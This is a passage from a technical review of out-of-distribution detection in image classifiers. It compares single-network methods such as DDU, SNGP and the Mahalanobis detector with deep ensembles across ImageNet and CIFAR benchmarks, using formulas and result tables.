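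In practice the guarantee is weak. ResNet-50 has 16 residual blocks, so even with $\alpha = 0.5$, distances could shrink by a factor of about 65,000 or grow by a factor of about 660. In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) also point out that distances cannot be strictly preserved when the features have fewer dimensions than the image. They found that convolutional layers need a loose limit for the network to stay accurate, and used $c = 6$ for a Wide ResNet. With a limit above 1, the argument no longer gives a positive lower bound on distances. Spectral normalisation may still discourage collapse, but only experiments can show whether it does.

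### DUQ and SNGP

DDU simplifies two earlier methods, both of which change the network's output layer. Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ), the method of van Amersfoort and colleagues, replaces the softmax layer with one reference point per class, called a centroid. For class $k$, with centroid $e_k$ and learned matrix $W_k$, it computes

$$K_k(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert W_k h(x) - e_k \rVert^2}{2 n \sigma^2}\right)$$

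where $n$ is the number of entries in the centroid and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the value falls with distance. DUQ predicts the class with the largest $K_k$. If even the largest value is low, the image is far from all centroids and probably OOD.

DUQ uses a gradient penalty to prevent collapse by keeping its outputs from becoming too sensitive or too insensitive to changes in the image. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation of this penalty speculative, because the penalty does not restrict every direction in which the image could change, so collapse remains mathematically possible. DUQ is also hard to scale. Mukhoti and colleagues could not get it to converge on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes.

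Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process (SNGP), the method of Liu, Padhy and colleagues, combines spectral normalisation with a new final layer. This layer approximates a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction a variance $v(x)$, which increases as the features move away from those of the training images. SNGP uses the variance to shrink the logits $f(x)$ before the softmax:

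$$p = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{f(x)}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda v(x)}}\right), \quad \lambda = \frac{\pi}{8}$$

For example, logits of 10, 5 and 5 give a top probability of 0.987 when the variance is zero, but only 0.73 when it is 20. The probabilities become closer to equal far from the training data.

Liu, Padhy and colleagues compared SNGP with an ensemble of ten ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and ImageNet-C. The table gives averages over ten seeds.

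| Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | ECE, clean | ECE, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 76.2% | 40.5% | 0.032 | 0.103 |
| SNGP | 76.1% | 41.1% | 0.013 | 0.045 |
| Deep ensemble | 77.9% | 44.9% | 0.017 | 0.047 |
| Ensemble of SNGP networks | 78.1% | 44.9% | 0.039 | 0.050 |

One SNGP network was about as well calibrated as the ensemble. On corrupted images, its calibration error was 0.002 lower, a difference much smaller than the reported spread of 0.012 for SNGP. However, the ensemble's accuracy on those images was 3.8 percentage points higher. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the Gaussian process layer, since a version without spectral normalisation already had calibration errors of 0.017 and 0.049.

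This comparison covers only images of known classes, so it does not measure OOD detection on ImageNet. It also reflects one method at its best. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2021) examined a range of single-pass methods and concluded that they detect OOD data well but are poorly calibrated under distribution shift.

### How DDU works

Mukhoti and colleagues asked whether the performance of DUQ and SNGP comes from their special output layers or their regularised features. They argued that the output layers require changes to training and extra settings, and that neither method can separate ambiguous images from unfamiliar ones. In DUQ, for instance, an ambiguous image halfway between two centroids can look far from both. DDU keeps the ordinary softmax layer and adds a simple density model after training.

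The first step is to train a network with residual connections and spectral normalisation, using the usual cross-entropy loss. Mukhoti and colleagues also make small changes to the residual blocks. In a standard ResNet, some connections halve the image's resolution by reading only one position in each two-by-two patch. DDU averages all four, which preserves more information.

The second step is to fit one Gaussian distribution to the features of each class. The trained network processes every training image once and produces a feature vector $z_i$ for each. If class $k$ has $N_k$ of the $N$ training images, its mean, covariance matrix and weight are

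$$\mu_k = \frac{1}{N_k} \sum_{i \in k} z_i, \quad \Sigma_k = \frac{1}{N_k - 1} \sum_{i \in k} (z_i - \mu_k)(z_i - \mu_k)^\top, \quad \pi_k = \frac{N_k}{N}$$

This step needs no gradient training and no OOD images.

The third step is to score a new image by the density of its features $z$ under all the Gaussians combined. A low density means that few training images had similar features, so the OOD score is the negative log density:

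$$q(z) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \, \mathcal{N}(z; \mu_k, \Sigma_k), \qquad U_{\text{DDU}} = -\log q(z)$$

The covariance matrices make the score depend on direction as well as distance. Suppose a class has two features that vary independently, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A point two units from the mean is one standard deviation away if it lies along the first feature but four if it lies along the second, where its negative log density is 7.5 higher. The older Mahalanobis detector uses one covariance matrix for all classes, whereas DDU fits a separate one for each class.

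In the final step, DDU uses softmax entropy to measure how ambiguous the high-density images are. A blurred digit that could be a 3 or an 8, for example, gets a high entropy but can still count as ID. For low-density images, DDU ignores the softmax probabilities.

To test this separation, Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on clear and deliberately ambiguous handwritten digits, then used pictures of clothing as OOD images. In a ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation, feature density had an AUROC of 99.9%, while softmax entropy had only 83.0% because the clothing and the ambiguous digits had similar entropies. In two networks without residual connections or spectral normalisation, feature density reached only 71.4% and 89.0%, which suggests that their features had partly collapsed.

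Mukhoti and colleagues also give a theoretical reason not to trust the softmax entropy of a single network. Suppose an ensemble has the same entropy for two images but higher mutual information for the first. By the entropy decomposition, the members' average entropy must be lower for the first image, so at least one member gives that image lower entropy. A user with only that member would rank the first image as less uncertain, even though the ensemble disagrees about it more. But this is a fault only if mutual information ranks images correctly, and the ImageNet-scale results of Xia and Bouganis cast doubt on that.

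DDU's density model is also large on ImageNet. With 2,048 features, each of the 1,000 covariance matrices has about 4.2 million entries. The matrices are symmetric, so only half of each needs to be stored, but that still comes to 2.1 billion numbers, about 80 times the number of weights in ResNet-50. DDU can therefore need more storage than a small ensemble, although it avoids training extra networks. Evaluating all the Gaussians directly takes about as many multiplications as running the network.

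Each ImageNet class has about 1,300 training images, fewer than the number of features, so the covariance matrix of its features cannot be inverted without an adjustment, such as adding a small constant to the diagonal. The detection results may depend on the adjustment.

### The ImageNet-O experiment

Mukhoti and colleagues trained ResNet-50, Wide-ResNet-50-2 (a wider version) and VGG-16 (an older convolutional network without residual connections) on ImageNet. They compared three scores from a single network with two from an ensemble of three networks. The OOD images came from ImageNet-O, a novel-class set of images that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. The table gives the AUROC in percent, with the reported spread over training runs.

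| Score | ResNet-50 | Wide-ResNet-50-2 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy, one network | 51.4 ± 0.6 | 52.7 ± 0.2 | 50.7 ± 0.2 |
| Energy, one network | 55.8 ± 0.8 | 57.1 ± 0.4 | 52.0 ± 0.2 |
| DDU, one network | 71.3 ± 0.1 | 73.1 ± 0.2 | 54.3 ± 0.1 |
| Entropy, ensemble of three | 60.3 | 60.5 | 58.7 |
| Mutual information, ensemble of three | 62.4 | 64.8 | 60.6 |

DDU beat the better ensemble score by 8.9 and 8.3 percentage points on the two residual networks, but fell 6.2 points short of it on VGG-16. The table gives no spread for the ensembles, but the single-network results varied by less than a point, so random seeds are unlikely to explain gaps of this size. The ensembles had three members instead of the usual five, and two more would probably help somewhat, though hardly by eight points.

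Mukhoti and colleagues interpret the VGG-16 result as evidence that density scores need well-regularised features. This interpretation fits the theory, but VGG-16 also differs from the ResNets in other ways. The ImageNet experiment does not compare the same ResNet with and without spectral normalisation, so it cannot show how much spectral normalisation contributes.

Using a separate covariance matrix for each class, by contrast, made a large difference. When Mukhoti and colleagues used one matrix for all classes, the AUROC fell to 61.7% on ResNet-50 and 64.2% on Wide-ResNet-50-2. Both values are slightly below the AUROC of the ensemble's mutual information, so DDU's whole lead depended on the separate matrices.

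### Why ImageNet-O favours DDU

Hendrycks and colleagues found that selecting ImageNet-O images by softmax confidence makes them harder for other networks to detect too, and softmax entropy performs close to chance throughout the table. Both ensemble scores use the members' softmax probabilities, so they have the same disadvantage, while feature density avoids much of it.

The experiment therefore changes both the number of networks and the kind of score. DDU's lead could shrink or reverse on another novel-class set, as Residual, another feature-based score, lost its lead over the maximum softmax probability on iNaturalist.

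Testing an ensemble that uses feature density would separate the two factors. The ImageNet experiment did not include one, but Liu, Padhy and colleagues tried something similar with SNGP on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. An ensemble of ten SNGP networks had a higher AUROC than a single SNGP network in three of four tests, by 0.7 to 2.1 percentage points, and a slightly lower AUROC in the fourth. Distance-aware features and ensembling can thus complement each other, so comparing DDU with a softmax ensemble does not show that additional networks are useless.

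*Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues, 2022) independently compared several methods on ImageNet-O and ImageNet-R, and its results show how much the test set matters. It counted both datasets as OOD, although ImageNet-R shows known classes in new styles, which is same-class shift. The ensemble had five members and used the entropy of the averaged prediction. The table gives AUROC in percent.

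| OOD set | Softmax entropy, one network | DDU | SNGP | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-O | 29.1 | 74.1 | 75.8 | 51.9 |
| ImageNet-R | 83.6 | 80.1 | 85.0 | 84.4 |

DDU was 22 points ahead of the ensemble on ImageNet-O but 4 points behind it on ImageNet-R, where even the softmax entropy of one network did better than DDU. A large lead on ImageNet-O therefore need not carry over to a different kind of shift. These results don't show how DDU would compare with the ensemble on other novel-class images.

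The two studies also report different results for the simplest baseline, softmax entropy. Its AUROC on ImageNet-O was 29.1% in this comparison and 51.4% for the ResNet-50 of Mukhoti and colleagues. One possible reason is that the selection of images affects networks differently depending on how closely they resemble the one used to select them. The baseline gap between the studies is as large as the gap between DDU and the ensemble in the second study. A single AUROC on ImageNet-O is therefore a poor measure of how much a method improves on softmax scores in general.

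### What the CIFAR results add

Mukhoti and colleagues tested DDU more extensively on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They used a Wide ResNet, compared DDU with ensembles of five networks and averaged results over 25 runs. The OOD images came from the other CIFAR dataset, from Tiny ImageNet (small images in 200 classes) or from SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The table gives AUROC in percent.

| ID and OOD sets | Softmax entropy | SNGP | DDU | Ensemble entropy | Ensemble mutual information |
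|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 94.4 | 94.0 | 97.9 | 97.7 | 97.2 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 89.4 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 92.1 | 91.3 |
| CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | 88.4 | 90.0 | 91.1 | 90.1 | 90.9 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 77.4 | 85.7 | 87.5 | 79.5 | 77.0 |
| CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | 81.5 | 78.9 | 83.1 | 83.0 | 82.8 |

These OOD images were not chosen to make softmax confidence fail, and the ensembles were the usual size. DDU scored within one point of the better ensemble score in four of the five tests and eight points ahead in the other. The description "as good as an ensemble" fits these results better than the ImageNet results, where DDU clearly beat the ensemble on two architectures and clearly lost to it on the third.

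The CIFAR experiments also tested DDU without spectral normalisation. Removing it lowered AUROC by 0.4 to 1.8 points in the three CIFAR-10 tests. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, AUROC fell by 5 points on Tiny ImageNet but stayed the same on SVHN. A Wide ResNet already has residual connections, and its feature density often worked well without spectral normalisation.

These results cannot show that DDU would match an ensemble across ImageNet's novel-class test sets. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, including many similar animals and objects, and its larger photographs often contain several things at once. One Gaussian per class may describe the features of such images less well. Kotelevskii and colleagues suggest this explanation for a difference they found between DDU and their own method, which can use different density models. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, their method also used Gaussians, and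 the two methods scored within 0.3 points of each other on all three OOD sets. For ImageNet they switched to a more flexible density model that does not assume a Gaussian shape, and their method scored 82.4% on ImageNet-O, compared with 74.1% for DDU.

Mukhoti and colleagues also found that DDU flagged corrupted CIFAR-10 images better than the other single-network methods, but DDU later scored poorly on corrupted ImageNet images.

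## Two benchmarks that compare many methods under one protocol

Most of the evidence for DDU comes from the researchers who proposed it, and Kotelevskii and colleagues compared it with a method of their own. Researchers may tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with. A benchmark lowers this risk because one team reimplements many methods and trains them the same way. Two such benchmarks include both ensembles and single-model methods on ImageNet. UIMNET tests them on new classes, and a larger benchmark from 2024 tests them on corrupted images of known classes.

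### UIMNET: known and unknown classes from one dataset

*What classifiers know what they don’t?* (Belghazi and Lopez-Paz, 2021) introduces UIMNET, a benchmark that splits ImageNet's 1,000 classes into known and unknown ones. This split lets UIMNET test detectors on new classes without a second dataset, whose images might differ from ImageNet's in more than content.

They used a trained ResNet-18 to compute the average features of each class. A clustering algorithm then repeatedly merged the two closest groups of classes until two groups remained. The 266 classes in one group became the known classes, and they took 266 unknown classes from the other. They trained classifiers only on the known classes and tested them on ImageNet's validation images, which have 50 images per class, for a total of 13,300 ID and 13,300 OOD images.

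The unknown classes tend to look different from the known ones because the split follows the last and largest division between groups. This probably makes the test easier than near-OOD detection. The split is also based only on labels, so an image from an unknown class may still show a known object in the background.

UIMNET includes eight training algorithms:

| Algorithm | How it works |
|---|---|
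| Ordinary training | Trains one network with the cross-entropy loss |
| Mixup | Trains on blends of two images and their labels |
| Soft labels | Replaces the targets 0 and 1 with less extreme values |
| RBF | Transforms the logits so that very large ones lead to nearly equal probabilities |
| Random network distillation (RND) | Adds a small network that learns to imitate another one with fixed random weights; the two should disagree on unfamiliar images |
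| Orthogonal certificates (OC) | Adds a small network that learns to output zero for all training images |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Averages many passes with random units switched off |
| MIMO | Trains one network to classify several images at once; at test time it receives copies of one image and averages its predictions |

Belghazi and Lopez-Paz combined these algorithms with six uncertainty scores. Three use the softmax probabilities: the top probability, the gap between the top two, and the entropy. A fourth measures how much the output changes when the image changes slightly, and a fifth fits one Gaussian per class to the features, as DDU does. The sixth is specific to the algorithm. For ensembles and dropout, for example, it is mutual information.

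They evaluated each combination with AUROC and two other OOD metrics, which both use a threshold that accepts 95% of ID validation images. One is the share of ID test images that the detector accepts. The other is the share of OOD images that it flags, which is roughly 100% minus FPR@95.

### Small gains from ensembling

The team trained every algorithm 60 times, once for each combination of two ResNet sizes, spectral normalisation on or off, five choices of training settings, and three random splits of the data. Entropy was clearly the best score. The table gives its results for ResNet-50 without spectral normalisation or temperature scaling, in percent. RBF is missing because the team could not get competitive results from it.

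| Algorithm | AUROC, one network | AUROC, ensemble of five | OOD images flagged, one network | OOD images flagged, ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.9 | 87.4 | 38.2 | 37.5 |
| OC | 86.0 | 87.1 | 35.8 | 36.7 |
| RND | 85.9 | 87.1 | 36.5 | 37.1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 85.9 | 87.2 | 35.7 | 37.3 |
| Mixup | 86.0 | 87.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| MIMO | 87.1 | 85.8 | 40.3 | 33.6 |
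| Soft labels | 84.3 | 85.6 | 31.8 | 33.5 |

Belghazi and Lopez-Paz recommended either an ensemble of ordinary networks or a single MIMO network. But the differences are small, and the first three rows show how much of them could be due to chance. OC and RND only add a network that the entropy score ignores, so all three rows describe the same kind of classifier. Yet their single-network AUROCs range from 85.9% to 86.9%, a spread of 1.0 point, while the ensemble's lead in the first row is 0.5 points. Averaged over the three rows, the ensemble leads by 0.9 points in AUROC and by only 0.3 points in the share of OOD images flagged.

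The ensembles were also unusual because they combined networks trained with the five different choices of settings, whereas the members of a deep ensemble normally differ only in their random seeds. The first choice followed each algorithm's recommended settings, and the other four used random values for the learning rate and similar quantities. For the single-network results, the team picked the network that did best on ID validation images. Each ensemble therefore averaged that network with four that did worse on those images, which may have reduced the ensemble's lead, although varied settings can also make members differ in useful ways. Picking the best of five networks takes as much training as building an ensemble from them, so the single network saved compute only at test time.

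MIMO flagged more OOD images than the ordinary ensemble, with about the same AUROC. This advantage depended on the set-up. With both spectral normalisation and temperature scaling, MIMO's AUROC fell to 84.6% and the share of OOD images it flagged fell to 34.0%.

Two findings are relevant to DDU. Spectral normalisation did not help. With it, AUROC fell from 86.9% to 85.8% for one ordinary network and from 87.4% to 87.2% for the ensemble. The Gaussian density score was not competitive. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz suspect that 266 classes are too many for density-based scores, which researchers had often tested on CIFAR-10's ten classes. Another possible reason is that Belghazi and Lopez-Paz fitted the Gaussians to only about 130 validation images per class, a tenth of what DDU uses, which makes the covariance estimates even less reliable.

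### Eighteen methods on corrupted images

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compares more methods than the other benchmark and tests whether any of them gives separate estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. It uses OOD detection to test the epistemic estimates. The paper reimplements 19 methods and evaluates 18 on ImageNet, leaving out DUQ because of memory and stability problems.

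Every method started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and was trained for another 50 epochs, with settings such as the learning rate chosen on validation images. An ordinary network reached 78.5% accuracy with this procedure. Each method was trained with five random seeds, and the reported results are the mean, minimum and maximum.

The test set for OOD detection was half clean ImageNet validation images and half ImageNet-C images at severity 2, covering all of ImageNet-C's corruption types. The OOD images therefore show the same classes as the clean images, only corrupted. Severity 2 is fairly mild, but it lowered accuracy by 27%.

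DDU had the lowest AUROC, at 67.5%. The paper shows the other AUROCs for this test only in a bar chart. The main methods ranked as follows.

| Rank of 18 | Method |
|---|---|
| 1 | Mahalanobis detector |
| 2 | Shallow ensemble |
| 3 | Deep ensemble of five networks |
| 4 | Monte Carlo dropout |
| 7 | SNGP |
| 15 | Ordinary single network |
| 16 | SNGP's Gaussian process layer without spectral normalisation |
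| 18 | DDU |

The deep ensemble did better than an ordinary single network, although ranks do not show by how much. SNGP ranked nine places above the version without spectral normalisation. UIMNET found no benefit from spectral normalisation, but it tested new classes and did not include SNGP, so both results can be right.

DDU ranks last here, but Mukhoti and colleagues report that it performs as well as deep ensembles. Their test used ImageNet-O, which contains new classes and is designed to penalise softmax scores, unlike the known classes with corrupted images in ImageNet-C. DDU also scores only the features just before the logits, where a classifier may already have discarded mild noise or blur. If so, its low AUROC partly reflects robustness to corruption, which the full-spectrum setting would reward.

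The starting point may also have hurt DDU. DDU is meant to use spectral normalisation throughout training, but here training began from an ordinary pretrained ResNet-50. If that network's features had already partly collapsed, another 50 epochs may not have reversed the collapse. The benchmark therefore tests DDU as an addition to an existing network, which is convenient for users but not how Mukhoti and colleagues designed it.

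### How the team built the two ensembles

Mucsányi and colleagues describe the deep ensemble as five independently trained networks. For ImageNet, however, they report a single set of starting weights, taken from a publicly available ResNet-50. The members therefore appear to have started from the same weights and differed only in the additional 50 epochs of training.

The ensemble departs from the standard recipe because its networks all start from the same trained weights. This probably keeps them more alike than separate random starts would, so the benchmark may understate what five fully separate networks can do. There is also no reliable measure of how much the ensemble's rank varies by chance. The ensemble's mean, minimum and maximum running times are identical, which suggests that the team evaluated only one ensemble.

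A shallow ensemble needs less computation than a deep ensemble because it has one network body with several output layers, called heads, each of which makes its own prediction from the same features. It counts as a single-model method because it requires training and running only one network. In the benchmark, the shallow ensemble ranked above this deep ensemble and took 0.065 seconds to process a batch of images, compared with 0.061 for an ordinary network and 0.482 for the deep ensemble.

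The two ensembles also learn differently. Each member of a deep ensemble has its own loss, while a shallow ensemble computes one loss from the average prediction of its $M$ heads. For an image with correct class $y$, the losses are

$$L_{\text{deep}} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log p_{m,y}, \qquad L_{\text{shallow}} = -\log \left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{m,y}\right)$$

The first formula averages the members' losses only for comparison, since each network trains separately. If two heads assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the correct class, the shallow loss is 0.357, the same as if both had assigned 0.7. The shallow loss therefore neither requires each head to be accurate nor rewards disagreement between them.

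In practice, the shallow ensemble's heads barely disagreed. On CIFAR-10 test images, their mutual information averaged 0.000 to three decimal places, compared with 0.037 for the deep ensemble. Similarly, *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) finds that BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights, is essentially equivalent to a single model on handwritten digits. The shallow ensemble still came second on ImageNet, so an ensemble that shares weights can detect well, but the low mutual information makes it doubtful that diversity between the heads is the reason.

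The shallow ensemble was much weaker on other tasks. When Mucsányi and colleagues measured whether wrong predictions on clean images received higher uncertainty scores than correct ones, the deep ensemble ranked third and the shallow ensemble sixteenth. When the classifier could decline to label its most uncertain images, the deep ensemble ranked first and the shallow ensemble seventeenth. A user who needs reliable labels as well as a corruption detector therefore has good reason to prefer the deep ensemble.

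### The Mahalanobis detector and tuning on OOD examples

The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class, and does so in several layers of a trained network. Let $h_\ell(x)$ be the features in layer $\ell$ and $\mu_{\ell,k}$ their average over the training images of class $k$. All classes share one covariance matrix $\Sigma_\ell$ per layer. The distance in that layer is

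$$M_\ell(x) = \min_k \, (h_\ell(x) - \mu_{\ell,k})^\top \Sigma_\ell^{-1} (h_\ell(x) - \mu_{\ell,k})$$

Next, the detector changes every pixel by a small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that reduces this distance. The purpose is to make the difference between ID and OOD images more pronounced. It then computes the distance for the altered image and combines the layers in a weighted sum:

$$\hat{x}_\ell = x - \epsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x M_\ell(x)), \qquad U_{\text{Mah}}(x) = \sum_\ell w_\ell \, M_\ell(\hat{x}_\ell)$$

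These extra steps make it slow. A batch took 1.54 seconds in the benchmark, about three times as long as the deep ensemble.

The weights $w_\ell$ make the comparison unequal. The detector learns them by logistic regression from a balanced set of ID and OOD images. For the OOD images, Mucsányi and colleagues used ImageNet-C at severity 2, the same kind of shift as in the test. No other method in the benchmark learned from OOD images in this way.

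Suppose noise raises the average distance in an early layer from 10 to 14 but leaves the distance in the last layer at 10, because the classifier has learned to ignore noise. The logistic regression would give most of the weight to the early layer, and the detector would become good at detecting noise. But a sharp photograph of an unfamiliar animal could still have a normal distance in the early layer, so the detector might accept it as in-distribution.

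The Mahalanobis detector lost its advantage even on stronger versions of the same corruptions. At severity 3, both the shallow and the deep ensemble overtook it. They remained the best two methods at severities 4 and 5, where the Mahalanobis detector fell below even the ordinary single network. All methods improved as the corruptions became stronger, but the Mahalanobis detector improved the least. Among the methods that did not train on corrupted images, the two ensembles led at every severity from 2 to 5.

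The first-place result therefore shows what a detector can achieve when its developers know the kind and strength of shift in advance. This is sometimes realistic. For example, a factory might know that its camera lens gradually gets dirty, and could collect blurred images to tune a detector. But a user who does not know what will go wrong should not expect the same result. Comparing a detector tuned this way with an untuned ensemble also mixes the effect of the method with the effect of the extra data.

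Other methods use OOD examples while training the network itself. In outlier exposure, the network learns to be uncertain on a set of outlier images. *Raising the Bar* (2023) tested different outlier sets on networks trained on CIFAR-100. With no outliers, a Wide ResNet detected photographs of house numbers with an AUROC of 81.5%. This rose to 84.5% with CIFAR-10 images as outliers and to 89.0% with images from 500 ImageNet classes. For detecting Tiny ImageNet, however, the ImageNet images gave 83.6%, less than the 85.6% from a set of 100 classes similar to those of CIFAR-100. These results are for small images, but they show that the benefit of OOD examples depends on which examples a developer has and on the images the detector later receives.

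### Fourteen ways to turn predictions into one score

Ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and SNGP produce several predictions for each image, and a detector has to turn them into one score. Mucsányi and colleagues tried up to fourteen ways of doing so and reported the best one for each method. Some scores use the entropy or top probability, computed either from the averaged prediction or from each member's prediction and then averaged. Others measure disagreement between members, using mutual information, the members' divergence from a central prediction, or the variance of their probabilities or logits.

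One score, the Dempster–Shafer value, uses the size of the logits. For $K$ classes with logits $f_1, \dots, f_K$, it is

$$U_{\text{DS}} = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} (e^{f_k} + 1)} = \frac{K}{K + e^{-E}}$$

where $E$ is the energy. The second form shows that, for one set of logits, this value ranks images in exactly the same order as the energy score.

The choice of score can reverse a ranking. In the earlier two-class example, average member entropy is higher when both members are undecided, mutual information is higher when they confidently disagree, and the entropy of the averaged prediction is the same in both cases.

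On ImageNet-C, disagreement scores were often not the best, even though researchers usually recommend them for OOD detection. For the Gaussian process layer, the average entropy of the predictions detected corrupted images notably better than disagreement at every severity. For Monte Carlo dropout, disagreement scores did about as well as the other scores at low severity but worse than them as the corruptions became stronger. For the shallow ensemble, replacing the best score with mutual information lowered detection to the level of an ordinary single network. UIMNET, which tested new classes, also found that mutual information performed worse than entropy.

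The supposed epistemic scores may offer no special advantage in this benchmark because mutual information and average member entropy ranked the ImageNet images very similarly. For all twelve methods that produce several predictions, the rank correlation between the two was 0.78 to 0.99, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data. To estimate how much, the team compared the methods' epistemic estimates with the disagreement among people who had labelled the images, and found correlations of at most 0.45. The remaining correlation apparently comes from how the methods compute the two quantities.

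The Mahalanobis score, by contrast, was unrelated to human disagreement about the labels, and its rank correlation with the uncertainty of an ordinary network was only 0.15. Mucsányi and colleagues therefore see promise in separating the two kinds of uncertainty by using one score for unfamiliar images and another for ambiguous ones. DDU has a similar design.

Reporting the best of many scores also affects the ranking of methods. It shows what each method can do with a good score, and keeps a poor choice of formula from lowering an ensemble's result. But it favors the ensembles, which had many OOD scores to choose from, while DDU and the Mahalanobis detector had only one each. Choosing the best score by its AUROC also requires OOD images, so the ensembles were mildly tuned on OOD images too. A user without such images would have to choose a score in advance, and might get a worse result than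 the benchmark reports.

### Weak transfer of rankings from CIFAR-10

Since training on ImageNet takes a lot of compute, researchers often develop methods on CIFAR-10 and assume that those that do better there will also do better on larger datasets. Mucsányi and colleagues tested this assumption by running their evaluation on both datasets and comparing the rankings of all combinations of methods and scores.

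For OOD detection, the rank correlation between the methods' results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet was 0.368. Across the benchmark's thirteen metrics, the correlation ranged from 0.084 for agreement with human uncertainty about the labels to 0.610 for calibration error, and it was 0.5 or lower on nine of them. The best method also differed between the two datasets on nine of the thirteen metrics. For OOD detection, the Mahalanobis detector came first on both datasets, but it had been trained on the type of corruption used in each test.

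Shift also affected performance differently on the two datasets. On CIFAR-10, stronger corruption lowered accuracy and made the uncertainty scores worse at separating correct from wrong predictions. On ImageNet, accuracy fell below 25% at the highest severity, but the AUROC for this separation stayed nearly constant for almost all methods. Someone who tested only on CIFAR-10 would have concluded that uncertainty scores become unreliable under shift.

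However, the experiments also differed in architecture and training. The CIFAR-10 experiments used a Wide ResNet and, for most methods, 200 epochs of training from scratch, whereas the ImageNet experiments continued training an existing ResNet-50. These differences may explain part of the change in rankings. This matters particularly for DDU, which had detected corrupted CIFAR-10 images better than other single-network methods when Mukhoti and colleagues trained it from scratch. Its last place on ImageNet could reflect the larger dataset, the shared starting weights or both.

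## Five ResNet-50 networks: how the choice of score changes the result

Comparisons between single-model methods and ensembles often change both the score and the number of networks, as the DDU experiment on ImageNet-O did. Xia and Bouganis separated the two factors by applying the same scores to five individual networks and to the ensemble of those five.

The networks were ResNet-50s trained from different random seeds on 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. On average, one network mislabelled 19.0% of the ID test images, while the ensemble mislabelled 16.3%. There were nine OOD test sets, all with new classes:

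- Near-ImageNet-200: other ImageNet classes that resemble the 200 training classes
- Caltech-45: classes from Caltech-256, a separate image collection
- OpenImage-O, iNaturalist, Textures and ImageNet-O
- Colorectal: microscope images of colorectal cancer tissue
- Colonoscopy: frames from videos of lesions in the gut
- Noise: 10,000 images of random pixels

Contamination should be a smaller problem here than in tests with all 1,000 classes, because an object from one of the other 800 classes is OOD.

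The table gives the mean over the nine sets, in percent. Ensemble MSP and ensemble entropy use the averaged probabilities, while average entropy and averaged energy are the means of the members' separate scores.

| Networks | Score | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | MSP | 84.47 | 66.55 |
| One | Entropy | 85.98 | 62.12 |
| One | Energy | 88.56 | 47.71 |
| Five | Ensemble MSP | 86.67 | 63.53 |
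| Five | Ensemble entropy | 88.21 | 57.97 |
| Five | Average entropy | 88.07 | 57.48 |
| Five | Mutual information | 83.46 | 78.84 |
| Five | Averaged energy | 90.16 | 43.38 |

### One network with energy, five with entropy

A single network scored by energy had a slightly higher mean AUROC than the ensemble scored by entropy (88.6% compared with 88.2%). Its lead was much larger at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, where it wrongly accepted 47.7% of OOD images, compared with 58.0% for the ensemble. This comparison changes both the score and the number of networks, so on its own it doesn't show that one network is enough.

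When both use energy, however, the ensemble's AUROC is 1.6 percentage points higher and its FPR@95 is 4.3 points lower. When both use entropy or both use MSP, its AUROC is 2.2 points higher, so the single network's apparent advantage came from its score.

For one network, switching from entropy to energy raised AUROC by 2.6 points and lowered FPR@95 by 14.4 points. This reduction in FPR@95 was more than three times the reduction from adding four networks. Switching scores also required almost no extra computation, whereas the full ensemble needs five times as much as one network. *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation* (Xia, 2023) later reduced the ensemble's computation by running the additional networks only on images near the threshold.

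With all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a single network using the energy score again beat an ensemble using the weaker MSP score but lost to an ensemble using energy. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained DenseNet-121 networks, another convolutional architecture, and tested them on iNaturalist, Textures and two sets of scene photographs. The mean AUROC was 86.6% for one network with energy, 83.8% for four networks with MSP and 89.0% for four with energy.

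### The reversal on near-OOD images

The averages hide large differences between the nine test sets. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| OOD set | Entropy, one network | Energy, one network | Ensemble entropy | Averaged energy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-ImageNet-200 | 78.18 | 75.96 | 79.70 | 77.60 | 77.94 |
| Caltech-45 | 86.13 | 88.23 | 88.15 | 89.99 | 83.75 |
| OpenImage-O | 86.21 | 86.43 | 88.14 | 88.30 | 83.46 |
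| iNaturalist | 89.64 | 90.78 | 91.05 | 92.43 | 81.97 |
| Textures | 88.69 | 92.93 | 91.86 | 94.55 | 88.43 |
| Colonoscopy | 92.94 | 95.40 | 95.22 | 96.87 | 89.11 |
| Colorectal | 91.95 | 98.25 | 93.63 | 99.08 | 82.14 |
| Noise | 83.61 | 91.99 | 86.95 | 94.00 | 84.92 |
| ImageNet-O | 76.51 | 77.10 | 79.17 | 78.64 | 79.41 |

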